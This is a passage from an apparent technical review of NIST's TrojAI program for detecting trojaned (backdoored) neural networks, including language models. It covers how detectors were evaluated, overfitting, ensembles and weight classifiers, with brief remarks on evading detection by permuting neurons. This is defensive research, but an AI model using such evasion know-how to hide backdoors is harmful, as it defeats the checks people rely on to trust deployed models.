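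The interval of about 12 hours between submissions depended partly on how busy the server was. The leaderboard showed each team how long it had to wait before its next turn. For slow detectors, the queue could cause a longer wait than the 12-hour interval. A server that runs three detectors at once, with a 36-hour limit, can complete only two full-length runs a day. If eight teams submitted detectors that used the whole 36 hours, each team would get a score every four days.

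If the queue is short, a team whose detector finishes in ten minutes can use nearly all its turns and might collect 60 scores in a month. Fast methods therefore get more feedback, in addition to meeting the time limit more easily. This helps their developers find bugs and test ideas sooner, but it also gives them more chances to overfit to the test models. An evaluator who suspects overfitting should probably check the fast detectors on the holdout models first.

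NIST could also run a container without a new submission from the team. It automatically ran official submissions on the public reference models, which showed how much better each detector did on models its team had already seen. When Round 3 opened, NIST automatically ran every container still in the shared Drive account on the new test models. NIST's *License* lets its staff use submitted containers for internal, unpublished experiments, for example to help design later rounds.

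### Configure mode

In the early rounds, each container held a detector whose thresholds and learned weights were already fixed. If the detector did badly on a new kind of model, an evaluator could not tell whether the method had failed or only needed retraining. From Round 9, NIST required every container to have a "configure" mode, which would help evaluators tell the two apart.

In configure mode, the container learns the values it needs from a folder of labelled models supplied by the server, and writes those values to a separate folder. In normal mode, it reads the values and scores new models for trojans. An evaluator can therefore retrain a detector built for one population of models on another, and test it there without the team's help. A security office could in principle do the same with its own models.

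NIST also required teams to move every setting they had tuned by hand into a separate file, with a permitted range for each. The evaluators could then change one setting at a time and measure how much the results depended on it. Some settings control how the detector learns, so changing them has no effect until the container retrains the detector. This is another reason for the configure mode.

NIST hoped that detectors would eventually configure themselves from example models without manual tuning, but it did not expect this of the containers it was then receiving. Retraining also needs enough examples. A weight classifier can make good use of a thousand labelled models but can do little with ten, and the reference sets were getting smaller.

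### Why the reference sets shrank

Reese and colleagues list the size of every dataset in the programme. The table gives six of the detection rounds.

| Round | Type of model | Reference | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | image classifier | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| March 2021 | text sentiment classifier | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
| April 2021 | text sentiment classifier | 48 | 480 | 480 |
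| September 2022 | image classifier | 288 | 216 | 216 |
| March 2024 | network-traffic classifier | 384 | 48 | 48 |
| October 2024 | large language model | 11 | 136 | none |

Teams had nearly eight reference models for every test model in August 2020, but by October 2024 they had one for every twelve test models. The decline was not steady, as the ratio returned to eight to one in the network-traffic round of March 2024.

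The number of reference models fell most sharply between March and April 2021, from 1,656 to 48 in two rounds on the same task. Reese and colleagues say that the programme reduced the sets on purpose, to encourage more general detectors. A buyer is unlikely to have a thousand labelled models of the kind it wants to check, so a method that needs them would be of little use outside the benchmark. The programme does not seem to have reduced the sets to save resources. The sentiment models averaged less than 20 megabytes each, and NIST had 2,106 more left over from the April round, although some of these had missed its accuracy criteria.

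For large language models, the resources needed to produce the models probably mattered as well. The models in the April 2024 round average nearly 13 gigabytes, about 80 times the size of those in the August 2020 image round. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that larger models made it harder to produce good and varied data.

The records are inconsistent about how small the reference sets became. Reese and colleagues write that some rounds released just one clean and one trojaned model, but the smallest detection round in their table has 11 reference models. For April 2024, the table lists 12 and NIST's documentation lists two, both trojaned. The documentation refers teams to the public repository Hugging Face for clean examples. This seems fairly realistic, since anyone can download the original of a popular open model but nobody supplies a labelled collection of sabotaged copies.

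Most of the contracted teams managed to adapt to smaller sets, according to Reese and colleagues, though weight analysis became less effective with so few models to learn from. Smaller sets also make it harder for a team to measure its own progress. A team with 1,104 reference models can set aside 200 for testing. With 11, even if the team tests on all of them, the measured accuracy of a detector that is right 90% of the time has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The leaderboard then becomes the only precise guide to whether a change has helped, so the team has more reason to tune its detector to the hidden test models. Holdout models would reveal such tuning, but the October 2024 round, which gave teams the strongest reason for it, had none, so the evaluators could not check whether it had happened.

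### Why NIST refused take-home tests

In a take-home test, the evaluator sends out the hidden models without their labels, and each team returns a list of probabilities. Teams can monitor their programs and restart them after a crash. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) describes a contest of this type.

NIST's main objection was that researchers could do part of the detection themselves. Many of the image triggers were coloured polygons, so a team could run trigger inversion on all 144 models and judge by eye which of the resulting patterns were planted. The team would get a good score, but its software might not work for a buyer who wanted an automatic check. Researchers could also study how the hidden models respond to different inputs and learn what kinds of trigger the evaluators were using, which would help them in the rest of the round.

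Take-home testing also removes the limit on computing power. One team could spend a thousand hours on the models while another spent ten, and the evaluator would have to rely on what the teams reported.

Whether these objections are decisive depends on the purpose of the test. TrojAI was meant to produce tools that work without an expert, so an expert's help would contaminate the results. An organisation that wanted to know whether skilled people can find trojans by any means would learn more from a take-home test. Reese and colleagues consider sequestered testing crucial to the programme, partly because it let them try detectors on triggers and model types the teams had never encountered.

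### The cost in engineering

Researchers usually write code for their own use, so they know which warnings to ignore and can restart a program when it stops. A container has to run without their help, on a machine they have never used and with models they have never seen.

A mistake that takes a few seconds to find on a laptop can easily take 20 minutes or more to find in a submission. After uploading a new version, the team may wait ten minutes for the server to detect it, then wait for the container to run, and then perhaps wait another ten minutes for the leaderboard page and the logs to update. The Smoke Test Server made this process as quick as the design allowed, but after the upgrade it could run only one job at a time, and a problem that arises with a hidden model would not necessarily appear with the server's few public models.

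New rounds brought more work for participants. In *object-detection-feb2023 is Live on the leaderboard*, Majurski (2023) asked them to base their submissions on an example container made for that round, and encouraged teams that had not submitted for a while to try again. Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped to involve the wider research community more than they did. This may be partly because building and updating a container takes effort, and an academic group can usually publish a paper without doing so.

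A low score can result from faulty code as well as a poor method. If a detector's code fails on a tenth of the hidden models, for example, each of those models gets 0.5. The leaderboard's error codes and list of missing answers help to identify such failures. They do not show when a bug makes the detector return a valid but wrong number.

### When the hidden models become public

NIST later published many of its hidden models. When Round 1 ended in August 2020, NIST announced that it would release the test and holdout models together with the reference models for Round 2. The catalogue entry for the Round 2 holdout models (NIST, 2020) is dated 23 October, six days before Round 3 opened. NIST took longer to release language models. Its record for the test models of the April 2024 round, *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), first appeared in August 2025. The *Trojan Detection Software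 Challenge* series also includes the models that no round used, with a warning that they might be poorly trained.

Publishing the hidden models makes the earlier results easier to check. Anyone can examine a trojaned model that every detector missed, find out what its trigger was and look for the reason they missed it. Researchers can also test new ideas on these models without building a container. In effect, the models become additional reference models. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020), the entry for the 288 holdout models of the February 2021 round, already describes them as data for developing detectors, though this may be standard wording.

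A score on published models is weaker evidence than a score from a sequestered test, because the researchers have the labels and can try as many versions of their detector as they like. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses TrojAI as one of its benchmarks. The detector takes images unlike those a classifier was trained on and alters them slightly to make the classifier more confident. Confidence tends to rise further in a trojaned classifier than in a clean one. The paper reports an accuracy of 90.7% when the detector has a few clean examples of the classifier's training data and 79.4% when it has none. The detector's threshold is set using a clean model, not learned directly from labelled trojaned ones, so there is less room for overfitting. But the researchers ran the tests themselves, with no 36-hour limit, so their figures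 are not directly comparable with those on an old TrojAI leaderboard.

Publishing a round's test models also conflicts with keeping the round open to new submissions. TrojAI eventually let teams submit to all its past rounds, but once a round's test models are public, a team can put a list of the models' hashes and labels inside its container and get a perfect score. An evaluator who wants to publish the old models and still accept new detectors has to train a new hidden set, which is affordable for 160-megabyte image classifiers but expensive for 13-gigabyte language models.

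## Re-run experiments: the same detectors on seen, hidden and other models

Reese and colleagues describe two experiments in which the TrojAI evaluators reran submitted detectors on further sets of models. In one, they ran the detectors from a single round on that round's reference, test and holdout models to look for overfitting. In the other, they ran the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two to look for over-specialisation.

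### One round, three sets of models

The evaluators chose Round 4 (February 2021), the summary round for image classification, for the overfitting experiment. NIST had released 1,008 reference models, half of them trojaned, and withheld 288 test models and 288 holdout models. During the round, the server ran every submission on the test models and the best submissions on the holdout models. The evaluators later ran the missing combinations of submission and model set, then plotted each submission's cross-entropy on all three sets.

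The clearest sequence of submissions comes from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, a team from the contractor Perspecta and Purdue and Rutgers universities. Its first submission did poorly. The next three did very well on the reference models but poorly on both hidden sets (test and holdout), as would be expected if the detectors had memorised the reference models. The fifth did worse on the reference models but better on the hidden sets, and it beat the round's target of 0.3465. Later submissions improved on it slightly, apart from one bad score that was probably due to a bug, since the team submitted another version almost immediately. The last three were much worse, possibly because the team had begun trying new techniques after beating the target.

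The second, third and fourth submissions scored better than the fifth on the reference models, but the fifth scored better than all three on both sets of hidden models.

TrinitySRITrojAI, the team led by SRI International, shows a milder version of the same pattern. Its first submission was barely better than answering 0.5 for every model. Later submissions did much better, and their test and holdout scores improved gradually together. In the last submission, both of these hidden scores improved again while the reference score got worse. A related team, TrinitySRITrojAI-SBU, never came close to the target despite making many submissions.

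Reese and colleagues base their two findings on sequences like these. The detectors had somewhat overfitted to the reference models. Test scores were not significantly better than holdout scores, so the teams do not seem to have fitted their detectors to information from earlier test runs.

### What the test-to-holdout result leaves open

Even with 288 models in each hidden set, only a large gap between a detector's test and holdout scores would have been distinguishable from chance. A detector that is right on 90% of models and always 90% confident has a cross-entropy of 0.325, close to the best scores in the round. The difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 0.055, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 0.11, nearly a third of the distance between the target and the score for always answering 0.5.

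Some of what a team learns from its scores would create no gap between its test and holdout scores. Suppose a team tries two upper limits on the size of a trigger and keeps the one that scores better. The leaderboard has then shown the team roughly how large NIST's triggers are. The holdout models have triggers of the same sizes, so the team's holdout score improves too. A gap appears only if the team has learned something specific to the 288 test models. Neither kind of knowledge helps a buyer whose attacker works differently, but testing on the holdout models can reveal only the second kind.

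A team could have extracted most of the test labels from the results files, but the similar test and holdout scores suggest that no team in the plotted sequences did.

Finally, this was one round, and one in which teams had enough reference models to measure their progress without the leaderboard.

### Test and holdout scores in nine rounds

In a study of combined detectors, Reese and colleagues also list the scores of the leading submissions in Rounds 1 to 9 on both hidden sets. These scores allow a rougher version of the same check in rounds that the re-run did not cover. The table shows how the submission with the best test score in each round performed on the holdout models.

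| Round | Reference models | Test cross-entropy | Holdout cross-entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (images) | 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.281 | −0.022 |
| 2 (images) | 1,104 | 0.324 | 0.389 | +0.065 |
| 3 (images) | about 1,000 | 0.299 | about 0.317 | +0.018 |
| 4 (images) | 1,008 | 0.322 | 0.323 | +0.001 |
| 5 (sentiment) | 1,656 | 0.252 | 0.241 | −0.011 |
| 6 (sentiment) | 48 | 0.255 | 0.296 | +0.041 |
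| 7 (named entities) | 192 | 0.297 | 0.322 | +0.025 |
| 8 (question answering) | 120 | 0.307 | 0.436 | +0.129 |
| 9 (three language tasks) | 210 | 0.326 | 0.391 | +0.065 |

The holdout figure for Round 3 is back-calculated from the average change that the evaluators report for the image rounds, because the Round 3 submission was not among the five best on the holdout models.

Round 4, which the evaluators chose for their overfitting experiment, has the smallest change of the nine rounds. The score got worse in seven rounds, and across all nine it rose by an average of about 0.035, a little under twice the standard error. Some rise is expected even from honest work, because the best of many test scores usually includes some luck.

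Round 8 is harder to explain this way. Its change of 0.129 is about 2.6 standard errors for a detector of this quality, which would be unusual even for the largest of nine changes. The other leading submissions in that round also got worse. For example, one from a different team, the International Computer Science Institute, went from 0.328 to 0.399. Either several teams had tuned their detectors to the test models, or the 360 holdout models happened to be harder than the 360 test models. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right, though a decline shared by different teams is some evidence for the second.

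The changes were larger in rounds with few reference models. In the five rounds with about 1,000 reference models or more, the best test submission got worse by 0.010 on average. In the four rounds with 210 or fewer, it got worse by 0.065. One would expect this if teams with few labelled models of their own relied more on the leaderboard. But there were only nine rounds, and the four with small reference sets were all language rounds. Rounds 5 and 6 shared a task, and the difference between their changes could easily be due to chance.

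Scoring on the holdout models would have changed the verdict in three of the nine rounds. In rounds 2, 8 and 9, at least one submission had a test score below 0.3465, but no individual detector with a published score got below that on the holdout models. The best holdout scores among these detectors were 0.383, 0.399 and 0.391, respectively.

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector from the Purdue and Rutgers group that takes a pattern found by trigger inversion and checks which of the model's internal features it activates. If these are largely the features that already separate the two classes, the detector treats the pattern as natural and does not report a trojan. In Round 2, up to 40% of the 552 clean reference models had natural patterns that were hard to tell from planted triggers. The detector reportedly met the target on both the reference and the test models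 in every round the paper covers, with a cross-entropy of about 0.32 and a ROC-AUC of about 0.90 on the leaderboard. In Round 2, however, the team's best test submission missed the target on the holdout models.

It missed mostly because its probabilities suited the holdout models less well than the test models. It ranked both sets almost equally well. In notes accompanying the code linked from PurduePAML's *Exray* page, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers reports a ROC-AUC for this submission of 0.89 on the Round 2 test models and 0.87 on the holdout models. For the entries the team lists from Rounds 1, 3 and 4, the two values differ by 0.01 at most. A programme that had used ROC-AUC from the start would have found very little difference between this team's test and holdout results.

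### Combining detectors

If detectors from different teams make different mistakes, a combination of them should do better than any one. The evaluators tested this in Rounds 1 to 9 without rerunning any containers. They selected the submissions with a test cross-entropy below 0.44, fitted a formula that combines the probabilities these submissions had returned for the test models into a single answer, and applied it to the holdout models.

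They tried two formulas. LASSO is a weighted sum of the detectors' probabilities, with a penalty that pushes many of the weights to zero, so it drops detectors that add little. The other compresses the probabilities into a few summary numbers and then fits a support vector machine (SVM), which is more flexible and can fit curved relationships. The last column shows the holdout score of the single submission that did best on the test models, the one an evaluator would have picked without combining detectors.

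| Round | Detectors | LASSO, test | LASSO, holdout | SVM, test | SVM, holdout | Single detector, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.274 | 0.221 | 0.189 | 0.258 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.267 | 0.716 | 0.266 | 0.414 | 0.389 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.165 | 0.171 | 0.191 | 0.232 | about 0.317 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.212 | 0.247 | 0.156 | 0.259 | 0.323 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.161 | 0.152 | 0.087 | 0.179 | 0.241 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.166 | 0.343 | 0.240 | 0.337 | 0.296 |
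| 7 | 14 | 0.226 | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.188 | 0.322 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.253 | 0.483 | 0.334 | 0.701 | 0.436 |
| 9 | 13 | 0.330 | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.605 | 0.391 |

In every round, at least one combination of detectors beat the best single detector on the test models. This is weak evidence, because the evaluators appear to have fitted the combinations to the labels of those same models, which means they used the test set as a reference set. Only the holdout scores are a fair test of the combinations.

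On the holdout models, both combinations beat the single detector in five rounds and lost to it in four. Both the wins and the losses were substantial. In Round 3, LASSO nearly halved the cross-entropy, but two holdout scores, 0.716 for LASSO in Round 2 and 0.701 for the SVM in Round 8, were worse than the score from answering 0.5 for every model. Across all nine rounds, the average absolute change in cross-entropy between the two hidden sets was 13.8% for the best single detector, 51% for LASSO and 60% for the SVM. Reese and colleagues conclude that single detectors are currently more reliable.

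A few overconfident answers could account for the worst of these scores. A weighted sum can fall below 0 or above 1, and must then be clipped to a valid probability. The evaluators kept the individual detectors' probabilities at least one part in a trillion away from 0 and 1. If they did the same with the combined answers, one completely confident mistake would have a loss of 27.6, which adds 0.19 to the average over the 144 holdout models of Round 2. Two such mistakes would be enough to explain the gap between LASSO's 0.716 and the single detector's 0.389.

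Reese and colleagues suspect that the combinations overfitted, partly because the detectors were too alike. The average correlation between two detectors' outputs on the test models ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the round. These correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem, because two accurate detectors usually both give the correct answer. If two detectors give yes-or-no answers, are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, their outputs still have a correlation of 0.64. At a correlation of 0.8, they would share about half of their mistakes, which leaves considerable room for a combination to improve on either one.

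Correlation also does not explain which rounds went badly for the combinations. Both did very well in Round 7, which had one of the highest average correlations (0.86), but lost to the single detector in Round 6, which had the lowest (0.69).

The single detectors' results are a better guide. The combinations lost in exactly the four rounds where the best single detector worsened most between the test and holdout models. Teams may have tuned some submissions to the test models, in which case a formula fitted to those models would give the tuned submissions too much weight. The holdout models in those rounds may also have been different enough to make weights fitted on a few hundred examples work poorly.

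A follow-up study of Rounds 3 and 6 suggests that the choice of formula mattered a lot. The evaluators used random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, here 1,024. Each tree sorts the models by whether a given detector's probability is above some threshold. One tree for Round 3 starts with a detector that output only 0.1 or 0.9, then uses a second team's detector if the output was 0.1 and a third team's if it was 0.9. The trees use only the order in which a detector ranks the models, so badly calibrated probabilities do no harm. Averaging over many trees also makes a completely confident mistake unlikely.

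| Detectors in the forest | Round 3, holdout | Round 6, holdout |
|---|---|---|
| All good submissions | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Team A only | 0.295 | none eligible |
| Team B only | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Team C only | 0.380 | 0.329 |

In Round 6, the forest, LASSO and the SVM all used the same seven detectors and were fitted to the same test models. On the holdout models, the forest scored 0.203, LASSO 0.343 and the SVM 0.337. Together, the detectors evidently held enough information to beat the best single detector, but LASSO and the SVM did not capture it.

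The gain came from combining detectors from different teams. In Round 3, five detectors from team A reached 0.295 and nine from team B reached 0.233, while a selection of five from all three teams reached 0.149. For a detector that always states the same, well-chosen confidence, 0.295 corresponds to being right on about 91% of models and 0.149 to about 97%. In Round 6, the smaller selection's scores also varied less. When the evaluators refitted the forests on 1,000 random subsets of the models, 1.2% of the forests using all seven detectors scored above 0.4, while none using the selected four scored above 0.33.

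These results are encouraging, but they cover only two rounds, and one of them was already among the rounds where the simpler combinations performed best. Nobody has reported results for a forest on Rounds 2, 8 or 9, where the holdout models caused the most trouble. To fit the forest, a buyer would need a few hundred labelled models of the right kind as well as several teams' detectors.

### Detectors on another round's models

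Each comparison so far has been within a single round. The second re-run experiment tested how far NIST is justified in warning that leaderboard results "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

The evaluators ran each detector from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models of the other two rounds. All three rounds used the same task, recognising invented traffic signs on road backgrounds, but the models and their trojans became more complex each time. NIST's records describe the February 2021 models, but not the August 2020 models, as adversarially trained, meaning that their training included inputs altered to fool them. Detectors are sensitive to such training settings.

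Many teams did poorly even in the round they had entered, so the informative cases are the three teams that did well in their own round. The table describes the evaluators' graphs in words.

| Team and round entered | On August 2020 models | On December 2020 models | On February 2021 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, August 2020 | well | carried over a little | poorly |
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, December 2020 | several submissions well | well | none well |
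| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, February 2021 | some submissions well | some reasonably | well |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, August 2020 | well | carried over a little | carried over a little |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, December 2020 | slightly better than ARM-UCSD | slightly worse than ARM-UCSD | slightly better than ARM-UCSD |
| TrinitySRITrojAI, February 2021 | not well | not well | well |
| ARM-UCSD, December 2020 | poorly | well | poorly |

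ARM-UCSD, a team from the chip designer ARM and the University of California San Diego, is the clearest case of over-specialisation. Its test score of 0.311 was among the best in the December 2020 round, but its detectors transferred poorly in both directions. TrinitySRITrojAI did slightly worse than ARM-UCSD in that round and slightly better outside it, so it would have been the better choice for a buyer with unfamiliar models, despite ranking lower on the leaderboard.

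Reese and colleagues count the Perspecta-PurdueRutgers results as a success for the programme because the team's detectors worked on more rounds each time. That is true, but nearly all the improvement is on older models. By February 2021 the reference models of the two earlier rounds were public, and the team could have used them to build or check its detectors. Good results on models from those rounds show that a detector can cover several known populations at once, which is useful, but they do not show that it can handle an unknown one.

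A buyer's situation is closer to running a detector on models from a later round, which nobody had when the detector was written. Detectors have a poor record on such models. The August 2020 detectors carried over to later rounds only slightly, if at all. The December 2020 detectors from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did well on two rounds, but none did well on the next one, two months later.

A low score on another round does not prove that a detector could no longer recognise trojans. The graphs show cross-entropy, so a detector that ranked the new models well but gave poorly calibrated probabilities would also score badly. ROC-AUC would have distinguished between these two problems. Retraining would have too, but these containers date from before Round 9, when NIST began to require the configure mode. The experiment therefore measures how a finished detector performs on new models without adjustment,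 which is the right measure for a buyer who cannot adjust it but a harsh test of the underlying method.

Some evidence suggests that a method can carry over better than these detectors did. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), from the Purdue group, reports results on the reference models of the same three rounds. Its detector needs no training on labelled models. It flags a model if the patch it finds for turning one class into another is below a fixed size. It also searches in the opposite direction, because a natural resemblance between two classes, unlike a planted trigger, tends to work both ways. The researchers explored its settings on 40 models from August 2020 and used one size limit for every TrojAI round.

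With that limit, the detector correctly classified 89% of the August 2020 models, 91% of the December models and 89% of the February 2021 models. Its cross-entropy was 0.33, 0.31 and 0.32, below the target each time. Without the search in the opposite direction, the detector missed the target in all three rounds.

There are two reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The researchers had the models and labels of all three rounds when they wrote the paper, so they could have dropped an idea that failed on the later ones. They also tested only on clean models and models with polygon patches, leaving out every model whose trigger was an Instagram-style colour filter because some of the rival methods could not handle filters. Within that narrower task, a rule about how planted patches behave still worked across three populations of models, and it did not have to be trained on labelled examples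 from each one.

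## Weight classifiers: detectors that learn how the models were made

A weight classifier learns the difference between trojaned and clean models entirely from the reference models, unlike K-Arm, which works from a rule about how planted patches behave and so needs no labelled models. The simplest kind is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of a model's weights by a coefficient, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the model is trojaned. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, from a group based mostly at Peraton Labs and funded by IARPA, tests one such method on seven TrojAI rounds and on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge.

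In the image classifiers of September 2022, the average size of a model's weights was distributed so similarly in clean and trojaned models that a threshold on it did no better than chance. The researchers had tested this first because a trojaned model has to react strongly to a small trigger, which might make its weights larger. A random forest that received the size of each layer's weights separately did better, correctly classifying 64% of the models it had not seen. The sizes evidently contained information about the trojans, though the researchers had no strong explanation for why.

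### The method step by step

The method compares a given weight in one model with the weight in the same position in another, so all the models must share an architecture. A round with three architectures needs three classifiers. Layers that differ in size between models, such as the final layers of classifiers with different numbers of classes, are no use for this, and the program ignores them. It then works through up to six steps:

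1. **Subtraction.** Many TrojAI models of the same architecture began as copies of one public model. The program subtracts that model's weights, which leaves only the changes made by later training.
2. **Normalisation.** It divides each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's weight matrix) by the standard deviation of its entries.
3. **Sorting.** In some versions, it arranges the entries of each tensor from smallest to largest.
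4. **Choice of tensors.** It trains a small classifier on each tensor alone, tests it on reference models left out of that training, and keeps the 25 best tensors. Otherwise, a table of 20 million word-embedding weights could crowd out a layer of 64 weights that says more about the trojan.
5. **Choice of weights.** It treats each remaining weight as a detector in its own right and keeps the 1,000 whose ROC-AUC on the reference models is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
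6. **Regression.** It fits a logistic regression to those 1,000 numbers.

If the chosen numbers for a model are *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>1000</sub>, the probability of a trojan is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_k w_k x_k)}}$$

where training sets the coefficients *w*<sub>k</sub> and the constant *b* to minimise cross-entropy, with a penalty on large coefficients. For TrojAI, the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by holding out a random tenth of the reference models 30 times and taking the value with the lowest cross-entropy on them.

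Subtracting the same numbers from every model can't by itself make the models easier to separate with a linear boundary. The researchers found that subtraction worked well with normalisation, presumably because the division then corrects for how far each model has moved from its starting point instead of for the size of its original weights.

Sorting deals with the arbitrary order of a network's hidden neurons. Suppose three neurons have incoming weights of 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3. A second network, trained from a different random start, might learn the same neurons in the order 0.3, 0.8, −0.1. If its outgoing weights follow the same order, the two networks compute the same function. But the first weight is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, so no single coefficient for "the first weight" makes sense. A layer of 64 neurons has about 10<sup>89</sup> possible orders.

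After sorting, both networks give −0.1, 0.3, 0.8. The regression can then use facts such as "the largest weights in this layer are unusually large", but sorting removes the information about which neuron each weight belongs to. The researchers also tried singular vectors and matching neurons across models, but neither reliably beat plain sorting.

### Results on TrojAI and the 2022 challenge

The table gives the leaderboard scores of the main version, which does not sort, on TrojAI's sequestered test models. The last two columns show the best scores by other methods.

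| Round | Task | Reference models per architecture | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy | Best other ROC-AUC | Best other cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | object detection | 72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| September 2022 | image classification | 96 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| February 2023 | object detection | about 40 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| July 2023 | reinforcement learning | 119 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
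| August 2023 | question answering | 40 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| August 2023 | reinforcement learning | 111 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

These scores date from 2024. Reese and colleagues describe the same method in their final report of January 2026 and reprint the scores without adding later rounds.

The results are impressive for such a simple method. This group got below the early rounds' target of 0.3465 in four of the six rounds using the same procedure each time, while rival teams generally tailored their detectors to each round. The procedure still needed new labelled models for every round.

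The group also submitted seven versions and chose the one that had performed most reliably on TrojAI as its main version, so the test scores probably influenced the choice. This would matter most for question answering, where the other six versions had ROC-AUCs between 0.81 and 0.95.

In the second reinforcement-learning round, the detector ranked the models fairly well, but its cross-entropy was about the same as for always answering 0.5. It failed completely in the February 2023 round. According to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, the test models in that round differed from the reference models in their triggers and in other ways. Only one technique, a form of trigger inversion, had a ROC-AUC above 0.8. A shortage of reference models probably doesn't fully explain the failure, because the method did well in the question-answering round, which had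 about as many reference models per architecture.

Weight analysis had some success in the February 2023 round, where the International Computer Science Institute's pipeline reached a ROC-AUC of 0.75. The pipeline uses summary statistics of each layer instead of individual weights. It took 34 hours in that round, compared with less than an hour in each of the other rounds Reese and colleagues list for it. Detectors that use summary statistics may work somewhat better on differently made models than detectors that use individual weights, but one round is little evidence.

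The 2022 challenge had four image-classification tasks, each with 250 labelled models that the organisers trained from random weights. The organisers never released the labels of their hidden models, so the researchers repeatedly held out a tenth of the public models and averaged the results. The scores below are therefore not from a sequestered test, and the paper reports no cross-entropy for them.

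| Images | Network | ROC-AUC without sorting | ROC-AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | five-layer convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | ResNet18 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | ResNet18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |

Scores like these can be far too high if the 1,000 weights were chosen using the held-out models. That does not seem to have happened here, because two of the unsorted scores are close to 0.5. Weights chosen using the held-out labels would score well above chance even if they were pure noise.

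### Why the starting point matters

Sorting helped a lot in the 2022 challenge but often hurt detection on TrojAI. In the question-answering round, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. The most likely reason is that the two sets of models had different starting points.

Fine-tuning a public model, which means continuing its training on a new task, usually moves most weights only slightly and leaves the neurons in their original order. Suppose one weight is 0.500 in the public model, its standard deviation across clean fine-tuned copies is 0.001, and poisoning adds 0.003 to it. The shift is three standard deviations, so this weight alone would give a ROC-AUC of about 0.98. In models trained from separate random starts, the weight in that position might have a standard deviation of 0.2. The same shift would then give a ROC-AUC of 0.504, barely better than the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

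Reese and colleagues make the same point about TrojAI. They write that fine-tuning many models from one source made detection "significantly easier" because a detector could examine how each model had changed from the source. According to them, the programme trained models from scratch whenever possible, to make the models more varied and detection harder, but used public models for object detection and for all large language models.

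Their chapter on the linear classifier says instead that the models in its rounds typically started from pre-trained networks. The scores support this for the image round of September 2022, in which the unsorted method had a ROC-AUC of at least 0.96 on each of the three architectures. Subtracting the public model also cut the cross-entropy in that round from 0.23 to 0.10. In the two reinforcement-learning rounds, where the models did start from random weights, subtraction made no difference to either score, as expected if there was no common model to subtract.

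For September 2022, the sorted version has a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on the leaderboard, but a breakdown by architecture in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* gives 0.94, 0.80 and 0.81. If the architectures were equally common, the overall ROC-AUC for those three figures could be at most about 0.95, so the breakdown probably comes from a different test than the leaderboard figure.

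Two results do not fit the explanation about starting points. The unsorted method had a perfect ROC-AUC on the CIFAR-100 models and on the reinforcement-learning models of July 2023, although both sets started from random weights. The paper does not explain these results. The trojans may have left a trace in parameters that keep a fixed position however the hidden neurons are arranged, such as the output layer's biases, of which there is one for each class or action. Alternatively, the evaluators may have given many models the same random start.

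An attacker can also exploit the order of the neurons. Reese and colleagues note that permuting the neurons of a finished network is easy in theory. A consistent shuffle leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but would ruin a weight classifier that doesn't use sorting. A buyer with the public original could probably undo the shuffle by matching each neuron to the most similar one in the original. Sorting makes the shuffle harmless but lowers accuracy, as seen in the question-answering round.

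### Learning the evaluator's recipe

As described earlier, a detector can rely on a difference in how the evaluators trained their clean and trojaned models, such as longer training for the trojaned ones. For a logistic regression, even a tiny difference can be enough. Suppose that the longer training shifts each of 1,000 independent weights by a tenth of a standard deviation. One weight alone has a ROC-AUC of 0.53. If the classifier knows the direction of every shift, the sum of all 1,000 has a ROC-AUC of

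$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.1\sqrt{1000}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.99$$

A classifier would do worse in practice, because real weights are not independent and it has to learn the directions from a limited number of models. But it could still legitimately pass both the sequestered test and the holdout check without using any effect of the trojan.

Nobody has shown that the linear classifier's high scores come from an accident of this kind, but there is some evidence that detectors depend on training settings. Reese and colleagues studied which models detectors get wrong, pooling 70 fairly successful detectors from ten teams in the August 2022 object-detection round. The detectors were right on 94% of models trained for fewer than four epochs (passes through the training data) and 75% of the rest. They were right on 85% of models with a learning rate above 3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> and 68% of those at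 or below it. In most rounds, the choice of architecture or dataset mattered much less than settings like these.

This evidence is indirect because the 70 detectors were of several kinds and the evaluators did not change one setting at a time. Some training settings may also simply make trojans harder to find. To tell the difference, an evaluator has to make new models with a changed recipe. In one small test of this kind, the sorted classifier still worked well when the researchers trained it on models with one trigger and tested it on models with another.

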